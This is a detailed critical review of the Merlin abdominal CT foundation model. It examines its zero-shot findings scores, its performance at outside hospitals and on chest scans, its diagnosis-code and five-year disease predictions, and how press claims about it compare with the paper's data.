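Most of the easy findings change a large part of the image. The hard ones include small or local changes, but also fatty liver, which affects a whole organ, so size doesn't fully explain the difficulty.

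Some urgent findings rank in the middle. Appendicitis has an AUROC of 0.72, and free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel, has 0.76. Bowel obstruction is higher, at 0.87. Blankemeier and colleagues name appendicitis and free air among the harder findings at an outside hospital, along with metastatic disease and enlarged lymph nodes. They list enlarged prostate among the easier ones there, although it ranks low in the Stanford test. Different phrases, patients and metrics could all contribute to this discrepancy.

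Merlin's image encoder seems to capture more than its zero-shot answers show. *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* left the encoder unchanged and used separate software to locate 44 anatomical structures in each scan. It collected Merlin's features for each structure, trained a small network to combine them, and matched the results with the report text. Training took less than an hour once the features were stored.

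The average AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.821, and to 0.837 when the method gave more weight to the organs relevant to each finding. Without this weighting, 24 of the 30 findings improved. Calcification of the aortic valve rose from 0.80 to 0.96, and kidney cysts from 0.62 to 0.78. The likely reason is that Merlin normally condenses the whole scan into one embedding, which dilutes the signal from a small area. Atherosclerosis, which can appear in arteries throughout the body, fell from 0.96 to 0.89.

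In a separate test on spine CTs from VerSe, Merlin detected fractured vertebrae with an F1 of 0.767 (95% confidence interval 0.623 to 0.867 in the paper's text, though its table gives the lower end as 0.630). If half of the test scans had fractures, always answering yes would score about 0.667, which is within this interval. Scans with and without fractures were also cropped differently, which may have raised Merlin's score. Fractures are also among the 30 Stanford findings, where Merlin's AUROC for them was a middling 0.72.

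### Is Merlin better without labelled examples than with them?

Blankemeier and colleagues also trained a linear probe on Merlin's embeddings to detect the same 30 findings. The probe's F1 was 0.641 (0.574 to 0.701) when trained on all the training scans and 0.577 when trained on a tenth of them. Merlin's zero-shot F1 of 0.741 was higher than both, which the researchers attribute to the link between images and language that Merlin had already learned.

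The comparison between zero-shot Merlin and the probe may not be like for like, as it would be surprising if 15,331 labelled scans made a model worse. The zero-shot test used balanced scans, but the paper doesn't specify whether the probe's test did. About 21% of the public test labels are positive. A classifier with the error rates in the earlier example would score 0.74 on balanced scans and 0.55 on scans with that mix. This drop is larger than the reported gap between zero-shot Merlin and the probe. The probe's confidence interval is also more than four times as wide as the zero-shot one, which also suggests that the two tests differ.

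Even a balanced test could put the probe at a disadvantage. It was trained on mostly negative labels, which tends to lower its predicted probabilities. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would miss many positive scans, and this would sharply reduce its positive-class F1. The probe's training was also short, at 10 passes with a low learning rate. An AUROC for both versions on the same scans would remove the effects of the cut-off and the mix of patients, but the paper gives only F1 for zero-shot Merlin.

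On chest scans, however, Merlin seems to work better with labelled examples. Myronenko and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.66 for zero-shot Merlin on the public chest dataset CT-RATE. A classifier that another team trained on Merlin's unchanged image encoder reached 0.80 on nearly the same scans. Labels may help more on chest scans because Merlin was trained only on abdominal CTs. Still, the result casts doubt on any general rule that Merlin works better without labelled examples.

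### Later models on the same 30 findings

Several models from 2026 have scored higher than Merlin on its own dataset. NV-Reason-CT, built by Myronenko and colleagues, answers written yes-or-no questions about a scan. It had an F1 of 0.753 on balanced scans, slightly above Merlin's 0.741, although it was not trained on any Merlin data. But the two models weren't tested on exactly the same scans, because the Merlin team never released its list of balanced cases and Myronenko and colleagues had to build new sets from the public labels. They also chose their question wording after trying several versions on the test scans, which tends to inflate a score. Training NV-Reason-CT took 128 high-end GPUs, while training Merlin took one.

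Most of the other comparisons use AUROC. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* collects results for several models, including FlexiCT-3D-VLM, Jolia and GreenRFM. The first two also answer from text, while GreenRFM is tested here as a classifier with one fixed output per finding. The paper's own model, STAT, uses a language model to turn each report sentence into a finding marked as present, absent or uncertain, often with a location. STAT then compares each finding with thousands of small patches of the scan, so the signal from a small abnormality isn't averaged over the whole abdomen.

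| Model | AUROC | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.773 | Phrases from *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* |
| Merlin | 0.777 | Jolia's eight pairs of phrases |
| Merlin | 0.825 | Test by the FlexiCT team |
| Jolia | 0.780 | Its own eight pairs of phrases |
| Merlin with features grouped by organ | 0.837 | Extra weight on relevant organs |
| NV-Reason-CT | 0.833 | Wording chosen on the test scans |
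| FlexiCT-3D-VLM | 0.872 | Trained on Merlin's reports |
| GreenRFM | 0.874 | Trained on labels for the 30 findings |
| STAT | 0.892 | Jolia's eight pairs of phrases |
| STAT | 0.923 | Name of the finding only |

Merlin's AUROC varies by 0.05 depending on who ran the test and how, so a difference of that size between models from different papers means little. STAT's lead over Merlin is more reliable because it is larger, at 0.115, and both models were tested with the same phrases. However, the image encoders of both STAT and FlexiCT-3D-VLM had earlier been trained on the Merlin test scans, though without the reports.

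Some scores don't cover the same findings. Another model, CT-IDP, scored 0.897, but on only 22 of the 30 findings. STAT scored 0.947 on those 22.

### Findings that the report doesn't mention

The largest obstacle to comparing scores is deciding how to handle findings that a report doesn't mention, which is most of them. The public test set has 5,082 labelled scans and 30 findings, or 152,460 scan-finding pairs, and the reports can be used to determine whether the finding is present in only about 22% of those pairs.

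The Merlin team left the unmentioned cases out, and so did the later tests in the table above. The remaining negatives are scans whose radiologist explicitly ruled the finding out, which may not be typical of scans without it. Counting every unmentioned finding as absent brings the test closer to a hospital's mix of patients, but it adds wrong labels, because radiologists often leave out minor or irrelevant findings. When *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* switched to this method, STAT's AUROC fell from 0.923 to 0.889.

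F1 can change far more than that. Fatty liver has 272 positive scans, 27 explicit negatives and 4,783 scans whose reports don't mention it. A program that says yes to every scan would get these scores:

| Scans in the test | F1 for always saying yes |
|---|---|
| All scans with an explicit label | 0.95 |
| Explicit labels, balanced half and half | 0.67 |
| All scans, with unmentioned counted as absent | 0.10 |

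## Does Merlin work at other hospitals and on chest scans?

Merlin works at other hospitals, but less well than at Stanford. At the only outside hospital with a published score, its average F1 for the 30 abdominal findings was 0.647, compared with 0.741 at Stanford. On chest scans, Merlin's embeddings are useful to a classifier trained on labelled examples. Merlin does much worse on chest scans with written prompts alone, and outside researchers found that many of those scores were close to guessing.

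### The three outside hospitals

Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin on the 30 findings using 37,855 abdominal scans from three hospitals, which they call Sites 1, 2 and 3. They used the same phrases as at Stanford and did not train Merlin further.

| | Stanford test set | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | California | Another state | California | California |
| Abdominal scans | 5,137 | 6,997 | 25,986 | 4,872 |
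| Mean age | 54.5 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Slices thicker than 3 mm | 0.1% | 98.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Scanner makers | GE 61%, Siemens 39% | GE 99.6% | Canon 95.7% | GE 91.5% |
| Scans at 120 kV | 57% | 60% | 95% | 92% |
| Mean tube current | 440 mA | 161 mA | 220 mA | 329 mA |

The tube voltage (in kV) sets the energy of the X-rays, and the tube current sets how many the scanner produces. Both affect image noise. Merlin's training data contained no Canon scans and almost no thick slices, so the scans from Sites 1 and 2 differ sharply from that data.

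For each hospital, the next table compares Merlin with its closest rival, a retrained 2D model that merges a scan's slices into one embedding.

| | Merlin's F1 | Closest rival | Rival's F1 | Merlin's relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 0.741 | OpenCLIP | 0.632 | 17.2% |
| Site 1 | 0.647 | BioMedCLIP | about 0.48 | 34.4% |
| Site 2 | Only in a chart | ResnetCLIP | Only in a chart | 15.7% |
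| Site 3 | Only in a chart | ResnetCLIP | Only in a chart | 8.9% |

The rival's score at Site 1 follows from Merlin's score and its lead (0.647 / 1.344 = 0.48).

Merlin ranked first at every site, but a large lead doesn't necessarily mean it did well. Its lead was largest at Site 1, where it grew because the merged-slice models' scores fell by 25.5% while Merlin's fell by about 12%. Blankemeier and colleagues give an average lead of 19.7% across the three sites. Without Site 1, the average is 12.3%.

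The paper describes Merlin's performance across sites as "consistent and accurate", which fits its rank better than its score at Site 1. If missed cases and false alarms are equally common, the share of wrong answers on a balanced set of scans rises from about 26% at Stanford to 35% at Site 1. Merlin's score at Site 1 is slightly below the 0.667 that always answering yes would get, although its confidence interval (0.607 to 0.678) includes that value.

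### What "worse than chance" means at Site 1

Blankemeier and colleagues report that every rival did worse than random chance at Site 1. They take this as evidence for Merlin's 3D image encoder, because the rivals had the same training data. The comparison suggests that processing the whole volume at once makes a model more robust.

The rivals' answers may still have been useful despite their low F1 scores, because a model that seldom flags a finding can have a low F1 and still classify most scans correctly. In a balanced test, a model that catches 35% of the cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other scans has an F1 of 0.48, just below the 0.50 expected from a coin flip, but classifies 62.5% of the scans correctly.

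This could easily happen at a new hospital. Thicker slices might move all the scans' embeddings a little closer to the "absent" phrases, and the zero-shot rule has no cut-off to correct for this. An AUROC for each model at Site 1 would show whether it also ranked the scans less well, but the paper reports only F1 for this test.

### Why the score fell

Blankemeier and colleagues blame differences in patients, scanners, slice thickness and reporting style. Their case is strongest for slice thickness at Site 1. Each voxel's value is an average over the full thickness of its slice. Suppose a 2 mm bubble of free air, at -1,000 on the Hounsfield scale, lies in fat at -100. In a 2 mm slice that contains only the bubble, the voxel has a value of -1,000. In a 5 mm slice, its value is 0.4 x (-1,000) + 0.6 x (-100) = -460, much further from that of air. Resampling the scan to a spacing of 3 mm, as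 Merlin's software then does, can't restore the lost detail. Free air is one of the findings on which Merlin did worse at Site 1.

The scanner's make is an unlikely cause at Site 1, because nearly all of its scans came from GE machines, as did 61% of Merlin's training scans. It is a better explanation at Site 2, where almost every scan came from a Canon machine. Manufacturers use different software to turn X-ray measurements into images, which changes the noise, sharpness and contrast. For Site 3, the authors point to the high share of GE scanners and of scans at 120 kV, but this is less convincing because both were already the most common in the training data.

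Reporting style can also affect the score by changing the labels, which come from searching the reports for the prompt phrases. Stanford radiologists use a standard template for normal organs, while those at Site 1 describe them in their own words. If unfamiliar wording causes the search to mislabel a scan, Merlin's correct answer is counted as wrong. Reporting style doesn't affect the answers themselves, because Merlin isn't given the reports during this test.

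Wrong labels alone probably don't explain the fall. About one label in five would have to be wrong to make a model that is right 74% of the time appear right only 65% of the time. Phrase searches can be more accurate than that, at least on chest reports. *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* (Wu, Witschey and colleagues, 2026) checked a similar search against the labels of a public chest dataset. When the search identified a finding, the dataset's label matched 94% of the time, and the search identified 86% of the labelled findings.

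The hospitals differ in many ways, and the paper has no experiment that changes one factor at a time. For example, averaging neighbouring slices of the Stanford scans would imitate thick slices without changing the patients, scanners or reports.

### The chest test

Site 3 also supplied 63,711 chest CTs, which Blankemeier and colleagues split into 57,468 for training and 6,243 for testing. They used the language model Qwen3-30B to label the reports for 24 conditions, such as lung nodules, emphysema and pulmonary embolism (a clot in a lung artery).

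The team trained a separate linear probe on Merlin's embeddings for each condition. Each probe was a logistic regression, which turns an embedding x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · x + b)))

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. The team counted mistakes on the smaller group more heavily, so a probe for a rare condition couldn't do well by always answering no.

They repeated the procedure with three models that had learned from chest CTs: CT-CLIP, M3FM and CT-FM. All three are foundation models, so the comparison doesn't show how Merlin performs against single-disease tools. Merlin's average AUROC was 24.7% higher than CT-CLIP's and 14.0% higher than M3FM's, and it equalled CT-FM's. These differences are relative, so if Merlin's average were 0.80, CT-CLIP's would be about 0.64 and M3FM's about 0.70. A figure caption in the paper describes Merlin as the strongest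 model on chest scans, but the main text reports the tie with CT-FM.

This result is impressive for a model trained only on abdominal scans. It shows that Merlin's embeddings contain information about the chest that a simple classifier can use. It doesn't show that Merlin can read a chest scan unaided, because the classifiers learned to recognise each condition from 57,468 labelled chest scans, nearly four times the number of scans in Merlin's own training set. The chest scans used for training and testing also came from the same hospital, so the experiment doesn't show whether the classifiers would work elsewhere.

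At least eight of the 24 conditions resemble findings on Merlin's abdominal list, including fluid around a lung, hiatal hernia and fractures. Two others, liver cysts and liver masses, are in the abdomen. The average over all 24 may therefore be higher than the average over conditions that occur only in the lungs.

### Outside tests with written prompts

Two outside groups have tested the released version of Merlin on chest scans without giving it any labelled examples. Myronenko and colleagues used 3,002 scans from CT-RATE, the public chest dataset used to train CT-CLIP. Wu and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, used 2,489 CT-RATE scans and 23,387 chest and abdominal scans from the Penn Medicine BioBank. They also tested Merlin on 943 abdominal scans from a public injury dataset released by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA).

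The table gives the average AUROC over all findings, with CT-CLIP for comparison. Several averages are calculated from Wu and colleagues' scores for individual findings.

| Scans | Tested by | Findings | Merlin | CT-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-RATE, chest | Myronenko and colleagues | 18 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| CT-RATE, chest | Wu and colleagues | 18 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Penn, chest | Wu and colleagues | 18 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
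| Penn, abdomen | Wu and colleagues | 30 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| RSNA, abdominal injuries | Wu and colleagues | 9 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

None of these averages is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. CT-CLIP beats Merlin on CT-RATE, helped by having trained on other scans from the same dataset. Merlin is slightly ahead on the Penn chest scans, which were new to both models.

Merlin's F1 on CT-RATE was also low. Myronenko and colleagues measured 0.36 with their better pair of prompts and 0.31 with the other. A model that always answered yes would score about 0.32, judging by how common the findings are in Wu and colleagues' CT-RATE scans.

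Scores for individual findings vary widely around the averages. Merlin is good at detecting fluid around a lung, with an AUROC of 0.89 on CT-RATE and 0.86 on the Penn chest scans. It scores 0.77 and 0.73 for an enlarged heart, but only 0.50 and 0.54 for lung nodules, and 0.53 and 0.57 for bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways). On each set of chest scans, it scores below 0.60 for nine of the 18 findings.

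Most of this pattern fits Merlin's training on abdominal scans and their reports. The lower part of the heart and fluid around a lung are visible on these scans, and the reports often mention them. The reports mention the airways and upper lungs less often. Hiatal hernia is one exception to the pattern. It is visible on abdominal scans, but Merlin scores only 0.56 and 0.52 on it, and it was also one of Merlin's weakest findings at Stanford.

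### How both chest results can hold

The probes got their weights from labelled chest scans, while the zero-shot test gets them from the text encoder, which was trained on abdominal reports. If the text encoder represents "emphysema" poorly, the weights can be wrong even when the scan's embedding is good.

In the invented example below, each embedding has two numbers. The first rises with emphysema, while the second reflects something irrelevant, such as the patient's size. The probe has learned the weights 1 and 0, while the text encoder supplies the weights 0.1 and 1.

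| Scan | Embedding | Probe's score | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Emphysema | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| No emphysema | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| No emphysema | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.32 |

The probe and the zero-shot scores use the same embeddings. The probe ranks both scans with emphysema above both scans without it, so its AUROC is 1. The zero-shot scores rank two of the four pairs correctly, so their AUROC is 0.5.

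Results on CT-RATE support this explanation. The developers of VoxelFM, another CT model, trained a classifier on Merlin's unchanged image encoder, and it reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for prompts. Myronenko and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.50 for the classifier and 0.36 for prompts.

CT-CLIP shows the opposite pattern in these tests. Its AUROC was 0.73 with prompts but only 0.57 with the VoxelFM team's classifier. Labels are unlikely to make a model worse, so that classifier may have suited CT-CLIP badly. In a separate test by Wu and colleagues on diagnosis codes, a linear probe raised CT-CLIP's AUROC from 0.57 to 0.66. Merlin's 24.7% lead over CT-CLIP at Site 3 might therefore depend partly on how the team extracted and used CT-CLIP's embeddings.

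### The abdominal scans at Penn

Merlin had an AUROC of 0.66 on the Penn abdominal scans, compared with an average of 0.77 in an outside test on Stanford scans, described in the previous section. Unfamiliar anatomy can't explain the Penn result, because Merlin was built for abdominal scans and the 30 findings have the same names as in the original test. The table compares the Penn and Stanford results for some of the findings.

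| Finding | Stanford AUROC | Penn AUROC | Positive scans at Penn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged spleen | 0.90 | 0.89 | 527 |
| Surgically removed gallbladder | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1,767 |
| Fluid around a lung | 0.93 | 0.86 | 902 |
| Ascites | 0.90 | 0.71 | 2,201 |
| Atelectasis | 0.68 | 0.68 | 3,213 |
| Appendicitis | 0.72 | 0.53 | 246 |
| Free air | 0.76 | 0.53 | 258 |
| Bowel obstruction | 0.87 | 0.52 | 494 |
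| Fracture | 0.72 | 0.51 | 683 |

Part of the difference probably comes from how the models were tested. Wu and colleagues describe using one pair of prompts per finding, such as "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion", while the Merlin team averaged over many phrases. They also seem to count a finding as absent when the report doesn't mention it, which lowered another model's AUROC by about 0.03 on Stanford scans. Their labels come from an automatic search of the reports, and they don't mention checking the abdominal labels against an independent source. Even their model, ACT, which had trained on Merlin's entire public dataset as well as chest scans, averaged only 0.68 on the Penn abdominal scans.

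But poor labels can't fully explain Merlin's results. On the same scans with the same labels, ACT scored 0.85 for bowel obstruction and 0.77 for free air, while Merlin's scores were close to chance. Either the prompts didn't suit Merlin or it failed to detect these conditions in Penn's scans. Running the Merlin team's full list of phrases on the Penn scans would help show which. This matters because bowel obstruction, free air and appendicitis can all need urgent surgery.

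Penn's average AUROC of 0.66 is not far below the Merlin team's own result at Site 1, an F1 of 0.647 on balanced scans, which converts roughly to an AUROC of 0.70. The conversion assumes that the scores of positive and negative scans follow bell curves of equal width and that false positives and false negatives are equally common. For Stanford, it turns the team's F1 of 0.741 into an AUROC of about 0.82, within the range of 0.77 to 0.83 that outside groups have measured there.

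## How well does Merlin predict diagnosis codes and future disease?

Merlin predicts a patient's current diagnosis codes moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.812 over 692 phenotypes. A fine-tuned version predicts whether a patient will develop each of six chronic diseases within five years of the scan, with an average AUROC of 0.757. Both results come from Stanford patients only. Blankemeier and colleagues didn't compare either result with a prediction from age and sex alone, so it isn't clear how much the scan adds.

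### From billing codes to phenotypes

The 16,553 codes in the Stanford data (5,686 from ICD-9 and 10,867 from ICD-10) became 1,692 phenotypes, with an average of about ten codes each. Some phenotypes combine codes with different but related meanings. Blankemeier and colleagues give the example of V12.55, for a past pulmonary embolism, and 415, for acute pulmonary heart disease. They argue that the two may look similar on a scan, though an old clot can dissolve without leaving a visible trace.

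On average, each of the 692 scored phenotypes applies to 3.1% of the test scans, so the average scan is positive for about 21 of them. This number is high partly because a scan that is positive for a specific condition also counts as positive for the broader conditions that include it.

Each of the 692 scored phenotypes has more than 20 positive test scans, which limits how much a single scan can change the AUROC. Moving one positive scan from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.2 when there are five positives, but by only about 0.05 when there are 21.

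### Why a code may not match the scan

Because the codes cover the whole hospital visit, a scan counts as positive for pneumonia even if the patient catches it in hospital ten days later. Conversely, a harmless kidney cyst may be visible on the scan but never receive a code, so Merlin's correct detection counts as a false alarm.

Some diagnosis codes depend on the scan itself. When a radiologist reports appendicitis, the hospital usually codes appendicitis, so the label nearly duplicates the radiologist's reading. Merlin's scores for diagnoses like this reflect what is in the image much more directly than its score for a condition like depression.

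Coding also differs between hospitals. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Merlin's embeddings, radiology reports and blood tests to search for early signs of disease, with diagnosis codes as the outcomes. They note that these codes can be missing, wrong or entered late, and can differ between institutions. In their Stanford data, reports of metastatic cancer predicted 32 later diagnoses. They replicated 26 of these links at a community hospital but none at the Mayo Clinic. Cancer doesn't progress differently at Mayo, and Holland and colleagues suspect that coding practices differ.

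### What the scores mean for a user

Merlin's average AUROC is 0.812 (95% confidence interval 0.808 to 0.816), but its scores vary widely across phenotypes. It exceeds 0.85 for 258 of 692 phenotypes (37%). Blankemeier and colleagues write that it exceeds 0.9 for 102 phenotypes, but their results table gives 93. NIH uses the figure of 102 and describes performance as rising to 90% for "a subset". The team identified this subset by Merlin's high scores rather than choosing it in advance, so Merlin will probably score slightly lower on the same codes in new patients.

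When only one of two scans has a given code, Merlin ranks that scan first about 81% of the time. But most patients a doctor or billing department handles don't have the condition. The table below shows what an AUROC of 0.812 implies for 1,000 scans if 31 have the phenotype. It assumes that the scores of scans with and without the phenotype follow bell curves of equal width.

| Share of cases caught | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
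|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 18 | 26% |
| 50% | 16 | 102 | 13% |
| 80% | 25 | 330 | 7% |

Merlin's average AUPRC of 0.142 is consistent with this. It is well above the 0.031 expected from guessing, but only about one in seven of Merlin's positive predictions is correct, averaged over all levels of recall.

The AUPRC is higher for common phenotypes, at 0.290 in the most common quarter and 0.050 in the rarest. The AUROC is almost the same in both, at 0.804 and 0.808. Merlin ranks patients about as well for rare conditions as for common ones, but when a condition is rare, far more patients without it can be wrongly flagged, which lowers the AUPRC.

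NIH quotes Blankemeier as saying that doctors could "jump straight from imaging to a possible diagnosis", but given these numbers, the diagnosis for a typical phenotype would usually be wrong. The Merlin paper also suggests that the model can identify the right ICD codes for a patient and so reduce billing errors. But Merlin outputs phenotypes, not individual codes. A phenotype can combine past and present illness, as with the embolism code, while billing has to distinguish them. Merlin could at most flag a code that someone may have forgotten.

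### The comparison with other networks

The main comparison for this task is with networks that the team trained itself, using the same scans and codes but no reports.

| Network | Training labels | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR | Codes | 0.736 | 0.088 |
| ConvNeXt (best of four versions) | Codes | 0.789 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-50 | Codes | 0.798 | 0.137 |
| ResNet-152 (Merlin's image encoder) | Codes | 0.801 | 0.140 |
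| Merlin | Codes and reports | 0.812 | 0.142 |

The Swin UNETR model compared with Merlin was small, with only 3 million weights. The closest model in performance was Merlin's image encoder trained without the reports, which scored 0.011 lower in AUROC and 0.002 lower in AUPRC. For the rarest quarter of phenotypes, it had a slightly higher AUPRC than Merlin (0.054 against 0.050). Reports therefore help little with this task, which is unsurprising because the diagnosis codes used in training are the same labels that the test uses.

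NIH describes the comparison models as specialists in each type of task and says that Merlin outperformed "several variants of two other models" on diagnosis codes. For this task, the specialists are general-purpose network designs that predict all 1,692 phenotypes at once, rather than tools for detecting a single disease. Merlin also outperformed other foundation models in linear-probe tests on the codes, and its scores rose with more training scans.

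### Does Merlin look at the right part of the scan?

A model can predict a code without detecting the disease. Suppose a condition affects only men. In Merlin's test set, 57% of the scans are of women, so a program that identified only the patient's sex would rank every positive scan above 57% of the negatives and tie with the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.57 + 0.43/2, or about 0.79. Age helps in the same way with the many conditions more common in older people. The Merlin paper gives no scores for age and sex alone, so we can't tell how much they contribute to the 0.812.

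Blankemeier and colleagues did check two phenotypes with counterfactual images, which are altered scans that show what would make Merlin change its answer. The method, called Latent Shift, uses a second network that compresses a scan into a short code z and then reconstructs the scan from it. The software calculates which small change to z would lower Merlin's prediction most quickly, makes that change and reconstructs the scan again. In symbols, with D for the reconstruction, f for Merlin's prediction and λ for the size of the step:

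z′ = z - λ · ∂f(D(z)) / ∂z

The altered scan is D(z′). Changing z instead of the individual voxels keeps the result looking like a real scan. If the software changed the voxels directly, it could lower the prediction by adding faint noise that would mean nothing to a radiologist.

In the first example, a patient had fluid around the left lung, and the altered scan showed less of it. In the second, an enlarged spleen became smaller. Merlin's predictions for these scans therefore depend on the features a radiologist would look at.

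This is reassuring, but it covers only one scan for each of two phenotypes. The team chose these phenotypes because their signs are well understood and easy to see in a 2D slice. They are also among the findings that Merlin detects best from written prompts. Shortcuts are more likely for conditions with subtle signs or none, and the paper has no such check for those conditions.

Wu and colleagues examined this problem more broadly in their own model, ACT. They trained linear probes to predict 221 phenotypes from chest CTs of patients with a suspected lung clot. ACT represents scans in the same space as 376,194 phrases from radiology reports, so they could list the phrases whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as each probe's weights.

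Many of the top phrases had little to do with the diagnosis. Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 phenotypes. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 phenotypes, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depression. Calcium builds up with age, so these probes may partly be estimating the patient's age. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15 phenotypes, including dependence on a ventilator. For cancer that had spread, the top phrases described drains, stents and earlier surgery, which are signs of treatment.

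Phrases about calcified or narrowed arteries dominated the top 25 even for 26 of the 71 phenotypes with an AUROC of at least 0.75. However, the leading phrases for pneumonia and bronchiectasis described those diseases.

The audit compares directions in the model's space and doesn't prove that a probe used calcium to classify any particular patient. It also examined ACT, not Merlin, which may behave differently. But Merlin learned from the same kind of labels, and nothing in its training discourages such shortcuts.

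As a possible remedy, Wu and colleagues limited the probes for 86 phenotypes to phrases that clinicians would accept as relevant, typically less than 0.5% of the total. The average AUROC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 without the limit, so the shortcuts weren't necessary for a good score, at least in ACT.

### How the five-year test sorts patients

The five-year test compares patients who developed a disease within five years of the scan with patients who stayed free of it for at least that long. Here is how the rules would apply to diabetes for five invented patients, all scanned on 1 June 2014:

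| Patient's record | Class | Use in the test |
|---|---|---|
| First diabetes code in 2011 | Already ill | Left out |
| First diabetes code in 2017 | Progressing | Positive |
| First diabetes code in 2021 | Healthy | Negative |
| No diabetes code, records continue to 2020 | Healthy | Negative |
| No diabetes code, records end in 2016 | Lost to follow-up | Left out |

The sorting is separate for each disease, so the patient who already had diabetes in 2011 can still count as healthy for osteoporosis. Merlin has one output per disease, and training ignores the outputs for which a patient has no usable label.

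These rules make the diseases look more common than they are. A patient who gets a diagnosis in the second year and then moves away counts as positive, while one who moves away without a diagnosis is left out. Suppose 10 of 100 patients develop a disease and 40 of the others leave early. The dataset then has 10 positives among 60 patients, or 17% instead of 10%. This inflated rate doesn't directly affect the AUROC, which only compares positives with negatives, but any percentage risk that Merlin gave a patient would be too high. Patients who die within five years without the diagnosis are presumably left out as well, and they are likely to be among the sickest.

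### Results for the six diseases

The most informative comparison is with the same ResNet-152 network without Merlin's training on CT scans. Like Merlin, it started with weights learned from ordinary photographs. The team also tested a version trained only on diagnosis codes and one that started from random weights. All four models then received the same fine-tuning. The scores are AUROCs.

| Disease | Positive / negative examples | Merlin | Codes only | Photographs | Random start |
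|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 90 / 513 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Diabetes | 80 / 474 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| High blood pressure | 111 / 404 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 69 / 518 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | 136 / 504 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Osteoporosis | 68 / 527 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
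| Average | | 0.757 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Merlin's training on CT scans helped most with ischaemic heart disease, where Merlin beat the network trained on photographs by 0.08. It also led by 0.06 for osteoporosis and cardiovascular disease. An advantage for these diseases is plausible because an abdominal CT shows calcium in the aorta and the density of the spine.

Merlin's training did not help predict diabetes. Even the network with random starting weights scored 0.74, and a Swin Transformer that averaged only 0.59 over the six diseases reached 0.73. This may be because the main clue is simple, such as the amount of body fat, and a network can learn it from 80 positive examples without earlier training.

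The reported confidence intervals look too narrow. For kidney disease, the interval is 0.74 to 0.81, but the data split implies a test set of only about 30 positives and 171 negatives. For a test set that small, a standard formula for the uncertainty of an AUROC gives roughly 0.67 to 0.87, almost three times as wide. Either the test sets were larger than the split implies or the team calculated the intervals in an unusual way. If the wider intervals are right, most of the differences for single diseases could be due to chance. Merlin's average lead is more convincing because it leads in five of the six diseases, although many patients are in several of those tests.

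The team repeated the experiment with a tenth of the labels, which left only 9 to 20 positive examples per disease. Merlin averaged 0.708, about the same as the network pretrained on photographs achieved with all the labels. This suggests that a hospital could build a risk model from very little data, though results with so few examples are erratic. The codes-only version scored 0.75 for ischaemic heart disease but 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, for high blood pressure.

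### "75% versus 68%" and "healthy patients"

According to NIH, Merlin could identify the patients at higher risk "75% of the time, versus 68% for the other model". The 75% is Merlin's average AUROC of 0.757, rounded down. The 68% doesn't match the paper's comparison, in which a network first trained on photographs averages 0.71 with the same labels.

The 68% has two likely sources. The network first trained on photographs averaged 0.68 with a tenth of the labels, so NIH may have compared it with Merlin trained on all of them. Or someone may have misread the paper's statement that Merlin did 7% better as a difference of seven percentage points, which would put the other model at 68.7%. The 7% is a relative difference (0.757 is about 7% more than 0.71). In either case, the real gap is between 4 and 5 points. The "other model" is Merlin's own network without Merlin's training, not an existing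 tool for predicting disease.

The paper describes the patients as "healthy at baseline", which only means that they had no code for the disease being predicted. Someone with advanced cancer could count as healthy when the disease was diabetes. The patients also had a medical reason for an abdominal CT, so the results don't show how well Merlin would predict disease in people who feel well and have a scan as part of a check-up.

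### Would age and a blood test do as well?

All the networks in the comparison use the scan, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scan is needed. The simplest alternative is to predict disease from age alone. Suppose the patients who develop a disease are on average 12 years older than those who don't, and that ages in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 19 years, the same as in Merlin's test set. Ranking the patients by age would then give an AUROC of 0.67. With a difference of 18 years, it would give 0.75, close to Merlin's average. The paper doesn't report the ages of the two groups.

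Blankemeier told NIH that, based on the five-year results, Merlin may be detecting features that people miss and that could serve as new biomarkers. That is possible, but a model that estimates age from worn joints and calcified arteries could produce the same results.

*Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026), which used hospital records rather than CT scans to predict later illness, shows why this baseline matters. A model with a learned summary of each patient's history did better on 93 outcomes than one with only age, sex and a standard score for existing illnesses, but the median gain in AUROC was just 0.006. Comparing two learned models with each other would not have shown how little they added to the simple one.

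*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) uses a design that would suit a test of Merlin. It compares a foundation model called HealthFormer with age, sex and body mass index as predictors of 30 outcomes. Where doctors already had a risk score, the comparison includes it. Examples are the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease and a simplified version of FRAX, which estimates fracture risk.

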